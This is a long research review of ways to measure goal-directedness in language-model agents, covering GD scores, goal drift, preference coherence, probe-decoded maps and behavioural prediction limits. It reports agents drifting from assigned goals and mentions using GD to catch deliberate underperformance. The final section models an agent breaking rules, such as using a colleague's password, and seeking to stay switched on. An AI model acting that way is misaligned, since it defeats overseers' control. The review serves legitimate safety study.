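An agent may fail any of these tests because it lacks the necessary ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024) counts competence as part of goal-directedness, since an agent that cannot achieve its goal poses less danger. In the paper's simulated negotiations and business decisions, GPT-4o generally did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, partly because it kept to its budget and calculated more accurately. By this standard, almost any improvement in a model makes it more goal-directed.

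Everitt and colleagues wanted to know how much of its ability a model actually uses. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is

GD = (actual − random) / (capable − random)

All three terms are average scores on a task. "Actual" is the model's own score, "random" is the score of a policy that chooses its actions at random, and "capable" is the best score that a policy with the model's abilities could achieve. A GD of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, so even a weak model can score 1. A GD of 0 means that the model scores the same as the random policy, and a negative value means that it scores worse. A value above 1 means that the tester has underestimated the model's abilities.

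They set four tasks in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high:

- In Information Gathering, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height.
- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. It only has to state its answer.
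- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the two towers. There is a 20 per cent chance that a random action replaces the one it chose, and a 20 per cent chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts it.
- The Combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues measured a model's capabilities by testing it on each part of these tasks separately. They asked it to estimate the height of one block, list as many arrangements as it could, work out the tower heights in an arrangement, pick the best arrangement, and build an arrangement they specified. They then simulated a model that made the same errors on each part but otherwise did everything right. For Information Gathering, the simulation added errors drawn from the model's height estimates to the true heights, then stacked the two blocks that now seemed highest. They repeated this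 10,000 times for each setting.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 7 and 6 centimetres high. The possible towers are 17, 16 and 13 centimetres high, so a random choice averages 15.333. When the model only has to estimate a height, it takes four readings and averages them. With errors of that size, it would confuse the two shorter blocks about 1.5 per cent of the time. When it has to build a tower, it takes one reading of each block and confuses them about 13.9 per cent of the time. Each confusion costs one centimetre, so

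capable: 17 − 0.015 = 16.985
actual: 17 − 0.139 = 16.861
GD = (16.861 − 15.333) / (16.985 − 15.333) = 0.92

Dividing the actual height by the achievable one would have given 0.99, which shows why the formula subtracts the random score.

### What eight models did

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task, subtask and number of blocks. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results describe model performance as of early 2025.

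Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on the two tasks that involved measuring were so slightly below 1 that the difference may have been chance. A common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then went on without them to build towers that were not the best possible.

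The difference between GD and performance was clearest in Plan and Execute. No model did this task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they built just as well during the larger task as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their GD was lower.

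The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar for rebuilding the collapsed tower. It was similar again for the median number of readings when estimating a height, apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Everitt and colleagues infer that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since all the tasks involved stacking blocks and several shared subtasks. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

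Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at Information Gathering when it was told to "really go for it" and worse when it was told that its answer didn't matter. The difference was largest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what Everitt and colleagues had estimated it could achieve, which is a little surprising for one of the two models with the highest GD.

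They also considered whether long conversations caused the poor results, since language models often get worse as a conversation grows. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so conversation length did not fully explain the poor results.

### Is the gap really a lack of effort?

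GD counts any shortfall from the simulated performance as unused ability, but a model might be good at each part of a task and bad at combining them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that open-source models generally struggled to recognise and combine skills from examples, and that examples of the simple tasks could even make them worse at the composite one. Everitt and colleagues reply that, judging by the logs, their models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, although in three of the four tasks they had to add a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure more but didn't also looks more like a lack of effort than a lack of planning. But this defence relies on blocks being a simple case. In reasoning tasks generally, the underlying skills and their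 interactions are hard to define, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026).

Everitt and colleagues also assume that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. A model that is equally careless on both therefore looks fully goal-directed. If the model in the worked example had also taken one reading instead of four when estimating a single height, the simulation would have put its ability at 16.861 and its GD would have been exactly 1.

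Finally, only the goal in the prompt counts, so a model can score low because it is strongly pursuing a different goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model pursuing that goal would have a reason to stop measuring. A similar conflict appeared in Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn's business simulation. GPT-4o did poorly only when the most profitable choices went against the company's values, or when they were illegal but the model was told that it would face no consequences. Arike and colleagues suggest that its training to avoid harm was responsible.

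In *GDM paper*, an online comment on the Google DeepMind study, Thomas Kwa objected that the test was already nearly saturated. By his reading, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 per cent, and even GPT-4 scored over 70 per cent. A later model could hardly score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the test could not show whether it was more goal-directed. The worked example supports his objection, because a model that took only a quarter of the readings it was capable of taking still scored 0.92. But the ceiling comes from the tasks rather than the formula, and tasks in which a little carelessness ruins the result would spread the models' scores further apart.

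Kwa's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that GD requires a task that divides cleanly into parts and a way to calculate from the parts how well the whole should go. Stacking blocks meets both conditions, but repairing a large program or running a negotiation probably doesn't. Everitt and colleagues hope that scores on tasks that do divide will also be informative about those that don't, which depends on goal-directedness being as stable as their rankings suggest. Kwa thought the measure might also be useful for detecting models that underperform on tests, whether by accident or on purpose.

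### Keeping to a goal over a long run

Building a tower takes at most a hundred or so steps, and nothing in the task favours another goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied longer runs with competing goals. They told agents running a simulated investment fund either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and split the shares into two groups, one for each goal. For 30 quarters, the agents received news stories and emails from investors and employees that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to change. Arike and colleagues followed Dennett in making no claims about the agents' inner states.

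They compared each run with a baseline run without pressure:

drift = share of budget invested for the assigned goal in the baseline run − the same share under pressure

If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. If the agent invests more for the assigned goal under pressure, the drift counts as 0.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models tested had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 away from profit and 0.25 to 0.37 away from low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one. The high scores therefore probably don't show weak goal-directedness. A human fund manager who kept getting emails from investors about emissions might reasonably conclude that the fund's aims had changed.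 The emails also caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show.

In a harder version, the agents first had to pursue profit as a means to an end for up to 64 quarters, then notice that the fund had reached its target and return to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested for the wrong goal in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling unsuitable shares they already held than at choosing suitable new ones.

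To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of the conversation. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive. In Orseau, McGill and Legg's comparison, "do what the earlier replies did" is a device description, and any test of a language model for agency should include it among the mechanical rules.

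Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test with more explicit instructions on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to drift further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

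A model's tendency to put its original instructions ahead of later messages was a poor guide to whether it would resist drift. Menon and colleagues tested this by adding a user message that directly contradicted the assigned goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original instructions in every run, but the model that did so next most often was Qwen3-235B, which had drifted in several other tests.

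Drift scores measure how closely an agent sticks to its assigned goal. An agent that moves its whole budget to the rival goal and keeps it there gets the worst possible score, yet an observer who had not read the instructions would call it highly goal-directed. Testers should score the agent on both goals to distinguish switching goals from no longer pursuing either.

### Preferences that nobody put in the prompt

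Drift and GD both start from a goal that the tester supplies. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that models have without being given any, mainly by asking models which of two outcomes they preferred. They call a model's preferences coherent if they cover every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. A utility function can summarise coherent preferences.

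*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utility functions predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic, where guessing would get half right. This is much better evidence than a utility function made up afterwards to fit every choice, because the functions were tested on new choices.

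However, this is evidence that models answer consistently, and their answers have no consequences. If a model pursued the outcomes it ranks highly, it should work harder when its work would bring them about, just as a rat presses a lever more for food it likes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between utilities and behaviour on this test. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences as incentives, and found no reliable effect. *AI Revealed Preferences* also cites work in which the preferences models revealed through their choices were only moderately coherent. Its own experiments therefore use choices between real tasks instead of questions about outcomes.

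The question format may also create some of the consistency. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the prompt describes two states of the world and allows only "A" or "B" as the final answer, so a model with no preference still has to name one. The experiment varies one option in steps and keeps the other fixed. If the steps run from worse to better, a coherent model should change its answer at most once. This is a stricter check than fitting a ranking, because it tests whether the answers follow the amount at stake.

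*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models how motivated they are before and after each task, then compares their ratings with the tasks they choose, the effort they show and how well they do. Arike and colleagues made a simpler comparison between what models say and what they do. They asked the agent at the end of each run what its goal was, and the models that drifted more also named the wrong goal more often.

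### Model, character or whole system?

With language models, these scores could describe several different things. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting text can infer what kind of agent probably wrote it, including that agent's beliefs and goals, and that this influences what the model writes next. On this view, the goal belongs to a character that the prompt evokes, and a different prompt would evoke a character with a different goal. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues count such characters among the things that can be agents.

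The takeover experiments fit this view. A model that takes over GPT-4o mini's fund has to continue the story of a manager who has already abandoned the goal. But the underlying model also matters. When Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini continue runs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, it kept to the goal better than in its own runs but still drifted much more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The similar GD rankings across tasks also suggest that some of a model's goal-directedness carries over from one task to another.

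The program around a model also affects its behaviour. By repeating the instructions before every step and saving notes between sessions, the program could keep a model on task for days, even if the model would lose track of the task on its own. Miehling and colleagues argue that a system of agents, people and tools can have a kind of agency even when its parts are much simpler. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations of several agents acting together, without first deciding whose goals to look for. They accept that the results are only relevant if the simulation resembles real use.

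A tester can avoid choosing one unit in advance by starting with the complete system that people will use, then replacing the model, the character or the tools one at a time. If the score changes only when she replaces the model, it mainly describes the model. If a new opening paragraph in the prompt is enough to change the score, attributing the goal to the model would be misleading.

The table compares the measures for a tester who has chosen a unit and wants to score it.

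| Measure | What the tester needs | Fit with language model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | A way to undo the agent's work or block its tools | Good, once she has ruled out repetitive loops |
| Devaluation and degradation | An outcome that can lose its value or arrive without the agent's help | Good in principle; Menon and colleagues' goal reversal comes close |
| Agents and devices | Lists of goals and mechanical rules, including "copy the earlier replies" | Possible for simple choices, but sensitive to the priors |
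| MEG | A resettable environment, a short list of commands and a target other than text | Good in small sandboxes, poor for conversation |
| Counterfactual adaptation | Control over what the actions do, and a way for the agent to find out | Frozen weights alone fail; an agent can pass within one conversation |
| GD | A task whose parts predict performance on the whole | Good for such tasks, but the best models of early 2025 were near the ceiling |
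| Drift score | Two conflicting goals and a long run | Good for loyalty to an assigned goal, poor for goal-directedness in general |
| Preference coherence | Many forced choices between outcomes | Easy to run, but weak evidence about action |

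## Do behavioural measures bring inner states back in?

A system can do badly on any of these measures because it is wrong about its situation. Suppose the mouse on the short track smells the cheese through a crooked pipe, so that the cheese always seems to be on the opposite side. A mouse that loves cheese will go the wrong way, at least until it learns better. MEG gives it the highest possible score, 0.69, but with a negative β, the same result as for a mouse that smells accurately and avoids cheese. If the pipe is crooked on a random half of the runs, the mouse gets the cheese half the time and scores 0, like a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. GD allows for a system's limited abilities, but the tester has to estimate those abilities from further behaviour, which false beliefs can also distort.

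Philosophers of mind have long known that a desire has no characteristic behaviour of its own, because what someone does also depends on their beliefs and other desires. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), credits this point to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if they know what it is, and not if they think it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke. They may also refuse it to avoid owing a favour. Block thought this was a decisive objection to defining desires as dispositions to behave.

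An experimenter could straighten the pipe and see whether the mouse starts finding the cheese, but she would first have to suspect that the pipe was causing the failure. With a language model, she can also examine the model's internals for signs of where it represents its target to be.

### A language model in a maze

Raghu Arghal and colleagues tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. At every step it received a grid drawn in text, with letters marking its position and the goal, and answered with a move up, down, left or right. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids and ran the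 agent ten times on each.

The agent always saw the whole grid. In an earlier version, where some squares stayed hidden until the agent came near, it ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also went back to known dead ends. These failures would have been hard to distinguish from a lack of goal-directedness.

When the agent could see the whole grid, 97.3 per cent of its moves were the best available on the smallest grids, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. The share fell from 100 per cent on open floor to 66.6 per cent in full mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference, which is good evidence that the agent was not simply favouring one direction.

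Keys did affect the agent. In some grids a key opened a door that blocked the route, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent).

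Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may have contributed, because they explained at length how keys and doors work. Either way, an analyst who counted only the goal square as an outcome would have attributed these detours to carelessness.

### Decoding the agent's map

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to find out what the agent took the grid to look like. A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. The main probe was given the coordinates of one square and the activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. It predicted whether that square held a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

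The map was coarse. The probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, with a best result of 75.7 per cent on the 11 by 11 grids. It nearly always found the goal and the agent, but spread each over several neighbouring squares, and it often missed walls. A simpler, linear probe labelled only 39.1 per cent of squares correctly on the 11 by 11 grids, so if the activations contain a map, it is not easy to read.

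Arghal and colleagues then judged every move against both the true grid and the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map, a pattern the mouse with the crooked pipe would also produce. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's failures came from a poor picture of its world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Even an irrelevant map would account for some wrong moves by chance. If the decoded goal were in a random place, perhaps a quarter to a half of all moves would lead towards it, depending on how many ways were open. In grids with few walls, the map accounted for 88.4 per cent of the wrong moves, well above that range. In full mazes, where the agent went wrong most often, it accounted for only 37.4 per cent, which chance alone could explain.

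The map was also a slightly worse guide to the agent's moves than the true grid. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were right according to the map and 86.9 per cent according to the true grid. Depending on grid size, 61 to 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong according to the map were right according to the true grid. In those cases the agent seems to have had better information than the probe found. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their own method, which reduced each blurred location to its single most likely square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing up to ten candidates also makes it much easier for any move to count as right.

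Mistakes in the map may also come from the probe. Arghal and colleagues trained it on the squares' actual contents, because nobody could label what the model believed they contained. If the decoded goal is two squares off, the error could be in the model's own map or in the probe's decoding of it.

A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves from the agent's activations. It produced all ten at once, so it could not build a plan by continuing its own guesses. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the agent reasoned, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because paths often continue in a straight line. The map became harder to decode after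 reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

None of this shows that the agent uses the map. To test that, Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, including attempts at the places in the prompt where the probes had worked. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Copying every layer at the text of the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about how the model stores a map. The information may be spread over many layers,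 as Arghal and colleagues suggest.

Even a map that guided the agent would be a belief rather than a goal, since a model instructed to avoid the goal square would also need to represent the square's location. The probes therefore help explain the agent's failures, but the evidence that it was trying to reach the square still comes mainly from its behaviour.

### Extracting beliefs from choices

An observer can sometimes recover this kind of information without examining the system's internals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent contains a model of the agent's world, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result. They also gave a procedure for extracting this model.

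Suppose a robot replaces the mouse on the icy floor, where a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.75. The robot tries to step right from the middle ten times, returning to the middle after each try. Before it starts, it presses a red button to bet that it will land on the right at most r times, or a blue one to bet on more than r. As r increases, a robot that chooses well switches from blue to red at r = 8, because the chance of landing on the right at most seven times is 0.47, and at most eight times 0.76. From the switch alone, an observer can infer that a single step succeeds with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred steps, the robot switches at r = 75, and the range narrows to between 0.744 and 0.754.

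The theorem allows for agents that make mistakes. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in the goals that the agent can handle. Let δ be its maximum failure rate, so that for each of these goals its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of some result is P, the extracted estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the icy step and goals with up to 101 sub-goals, this is about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.09 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

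The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed rules under which every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also choose deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden worlds, random behaviour and less general agents. However, the result requires an agent that looks ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its very next action while its policy puts no limits on any of the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best, not how good that action is.

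The procedure was tested on an agent in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the extracted model was still accurate on average. The model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

A policy already determines some of what an analyst might look for inside an agent, which narrows the gap between behaviour and inner states. If the agent in the maze could carry out enough different instructions, its choices would reveal what it had learned about the walls. Richens and colleagues' procedure for finding a world model needs only the policy. They point out that when researchers use a probe to find a world model, it can be unclear whether the model was in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

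For the same reason, the result does not show that anything inside the agent works like a map. The proof applies equally to an enormous table that lists the same choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. The model they recover also describes, to within some error, how the world works rather than how the agent takes it to be. To recover the agent's own view, they have to assume that the agent has one and acts on it fairly consistently.

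The observer must also know the system's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal when the world is known, whereas Richens and colleagues infer the world when the goals are known. In the crooked pipe example, the observer has only the mouse's policy and is unsure of both its goal and its beliefs. Giving a system instructions solves this only if the system tries to follow them, and a measure of goal-directedness is partly meant to test whether it does.

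### Where prediction from behaviour runs out

An observer who can only watch an agent can infer less. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its behaviour in another when its beliefs are unknown. They began by assuming, in the observer's favour, that the agent always does what it expects to be best, that the observer can see the utility it is maximising, and that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed.

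Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Treatment A helps 40 per cent of patients and treatment B helps 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes B. Its owners then want to use it for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level only 40 per cent of the original patients had. In the example, two sets of beliefs give identical predictions for the original patients but different predictions for the new ones.

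| Patients | Chance that A helps | Chance that B helps |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either set of beliefs | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, first set of beliefs | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, second set of beliefs | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first set of beliefs would keep prescribing B, while one with the second set would switch to A. The observer can't tell from the record which AI she has.

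The reason is a simple gap in the data. Among the 40 per cent who already had the new blood pressure, A helped half and B helped everyone, which makes 0.2 and 0.4 of all patients. For the other 60 per cent, nobody has seen what either treatment does at that blood pressure. The advantage of B over A, as the AI sees it, could therefore lie anywhere between

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4
(0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8

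If 90 per cent of the original patients had had the new blood pressure, only 10 per cent would have been unknown, and any lead of more than 0.1 among the 90 per cent would have been enough to determine the AI's decision. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But if someone tells the AI that patients' blood pressure will be different but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

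The observer can predict even less about the AI's choice if she doesn't know its goal. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of the patients who do well as healthy. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If she knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the intended one, she can infer nothing about which treatment it will prefer.

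Some beliefs cannot be inferred from this kind of record. Bellot and colleagues treat an AI as intending to be fair if it believes that the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that any behaviour in the familiar environment is compatible with such an intention. An observer therefore cannot establish either that the AI intends to be unfair or that it comes close to being fair.

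This does not contradict the theorem about world models. The observer in that theorem can set the agent many different goals, until they can infer from its choices what every action does, whereas the observer of the medical AI watches it pursue one goal, and for most patients the combination that matters never comes up. Even an agent that can reach every goal in its world may fail when the world changes. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent need not know which of two simultaneous events causes the other, which matters once someone interferes with one of them.

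The two possible medical AIs do behave differently, if "behaviour" includes what they would prescribe to patients on the second drug. Someone who defines goal-directedness by everything a system would do, as Shimi did, can accept both results without mentioning internals. Bellot and colleagues say that their models of the AI's beliefs only track its behaviour, and they make no claim about its cognitive architecture. The problem is practical for anyone who hopes to measure goals without looking inside. A tester who cannot safely try the second drug has a good reason to examine the AI's internals, if she can learn from them which set of beliefs it has.

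### Block's lookup table

Block argued that even a complete record of what a system would do is not enough to show that it is intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party always replies sensibly. A simple machine stores the list. After each of its human partner's remarks, it finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types the next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

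He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. That processing need not resemble ours, and he accepted that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, but some ways of producing the behaviour don't count. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that even brilliant games are no evidence of his own ability.

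One could build an artificial mouse in the same way, from a table that lists the step a cheese-loving mouse would take next after every possible sequence of sights and smells. Any measure that depends only on the policy must give the table and the mouse the same score. If pursuing a goal requires the right kind of processing, such a measure wrongly scores the table as highly as the mouse, and no definition that ignores internals can be correct. Block was writing about intelligence, though, and goal-directedness may require less. A thermostat is a borderline case of goal-directedness, even though it is no more intelligent than his machine.

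His critics have defended behavioural tests in different ways. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour reveals this, not its inner processes. According to *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), no memorising machine could pass a test like Turing's, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation. The number of possible conversations supports this claim. If the human partner had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10⁹⁰ different conversations, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

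Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, so its size doesn't refute him. But size matters for measurement, because in practice a system that passes a broad enough test cannot be a lookup table. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about its internals, even if the definition ignores them. Narrow tests don't provide this evidence. For one 7 by 7 grid, a table of the best move from every square has fewer than 49 entries, and a network could easily memorise it. The maze experiment used 300 random grids, which makes memorisation a much less likely explanation.

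### Attitudes without inner correlates

Interpretationists, who develop Dennett's line of thought, would say the table mouse lacks nothing. On their view, a system can have beliefs and intentions because of patterns in its behaviour as a whole, whether or not any neuron corresponds to them, and it need not be intelligent or conscious. Lederman and Mahowald apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They argue that if the view is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to desires in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025).

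An interpretationist responds to the crooked pipe by looking for a better overall interpretation. She compares "it loves cheese and is wrong about where the cheese is" with "it hates cheese and knows where the cheese is", and chooses whichever predicts the mouse's behaviour better across many situations. This brings beliefs back in, but as part of the description rather than as parts of the mouse. Her view is compatible with a measure that ignores internals, but not with a ban on words like "believes", because she has to attribute beliefs and goals together.

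### Reading attitudes from the inside

The philosopher David Chalmers wants to read attitudes from a system's internals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system. It would take a description of an AI's algorithm, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and list the AI's beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. An extended version would also identify the mechanism behind each attitude. Chalmers says we have only piecemeal versions of thought logging for people, based largely on behaviour.

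Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw evidence from both internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider the behavioural evidence more limited for language models than for people, but point out that researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

A reliable thought log would show whether the mouse hated cheese or was mistaken about where the cheese was, and measuring behaviour would become the second-best method. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that a model's internals alone can provide such a log. A probe that seems to detect which statements a model takes to be true may instead detect which ones experts widely believe, since the two mostly coincide in the training data. They describe one such probe that failed on sentences containing a negation.

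Even a probe without this flaw might not distinguish believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence during a trial without believing in it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that to tell them apart, a researcher has to change the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does. By that standard, the decoded map in the maze could be a belief or just a working assumption.

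Desires depend on behaviour even more directly. The usual criteria for having a desire include a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy it if one's beliefs were true. An internal state with no such connection to action would not be a desire, even if a probe could read it clearly. Friedman and Duede therefore want tests of behaviour across many contexts to come first, with probes and similar tools in support. This seems right for goals, but internal evidence is still needed. Predicting what a desire would lead a system to do in a new situation requires knowing the system's beliefs, and the medical AI example shows that a limited record may reveal little about them.

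*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* treats goals as internal. It distinguishes systems that merely appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores information about a goal and keeps it stable, and proposes using interventions to tell them apart. This resembles Flint's retargetability, in which a small internal change gives a system a new target. The table mouse would presumably fail such a test, because giving it a new goal would mean rewriting an enormous number of entries. On this view, a behavioural score can be good evidence that a system has a goal, but whether it has one depends on its internal mechanism.

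### Cheese or the smell of cheese?

We can describe the mouse with the crooked pipe without mental vocabulary by saying that it goes wherever the smell comes from. This predicts its moves, including what it will do once someone straightens the pipe. But it makes the smell the mouse's goal, rather than the cheese. To keep cheese as the goal, we have to allow that the mouse can be wrong about where the cheese is, which seems to attribute a belief to it.

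She can run one more experiment by leaving the pipe crooked and waiting. A mouse that is after the cheese should eventually learn to go the other way, while a mouse that is after the smell should keep following it.

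## Does a high score predict risky pursuit of goals?

Researchers who measure goal-directedness in AI systems often suspect that strongly goal-directed systems are more dangerous than weakly goal-directed ones. The argument goes back to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Some things help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, money, computing power and access to more files. Acting to secure them is called instrumental behaviour. A system has little reason to leave the permitted route to its goal while that route works. When something blocks the route, a weakly goal-directed system gives up, while a strongly goal-directed one looks for another, which may involve using a colleague's password.

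A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose that finishing a task is worth V to an agent, that breaking a rule costs it c, and that the permitted route works with probability p. A forbidden shortcut always works. The permitted route is worth pV and the shortcut V − c, so the agent should take the shortcut if

V · (1 − p) > c

If the permitted route works 99 per cent of the time, the agent breaks the rule only if c is less than a hundredth of V. If that route is blocked, it breaks the rule whenever c is less than V.

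### What the score leaves out

The same model shows why a higher score need not mean more rule-breaking. Suppose the permitted route is blocked, V is 1, and the agent uses MEG's noisy choice rule, with rationality parameter β, to choose between the shortcut and giving up. The table gives the probability that it takes the shortcut.

| Cost of breaking the rule | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
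| 1.5 | 38% | 8% |

Raising β makes the first agent break the rule more often and the second less often. Yet at β = 5 both have a MEG of 0.42 for their own utility functions, because they pursue their different goals equally strongly. If an analyst counts only finishing the task as the goal, the second agent's restraint looks like failure. Under GD, a model that could have finished by breaking a rule, but didn't, would likewise count as leaving some of its ability unused.

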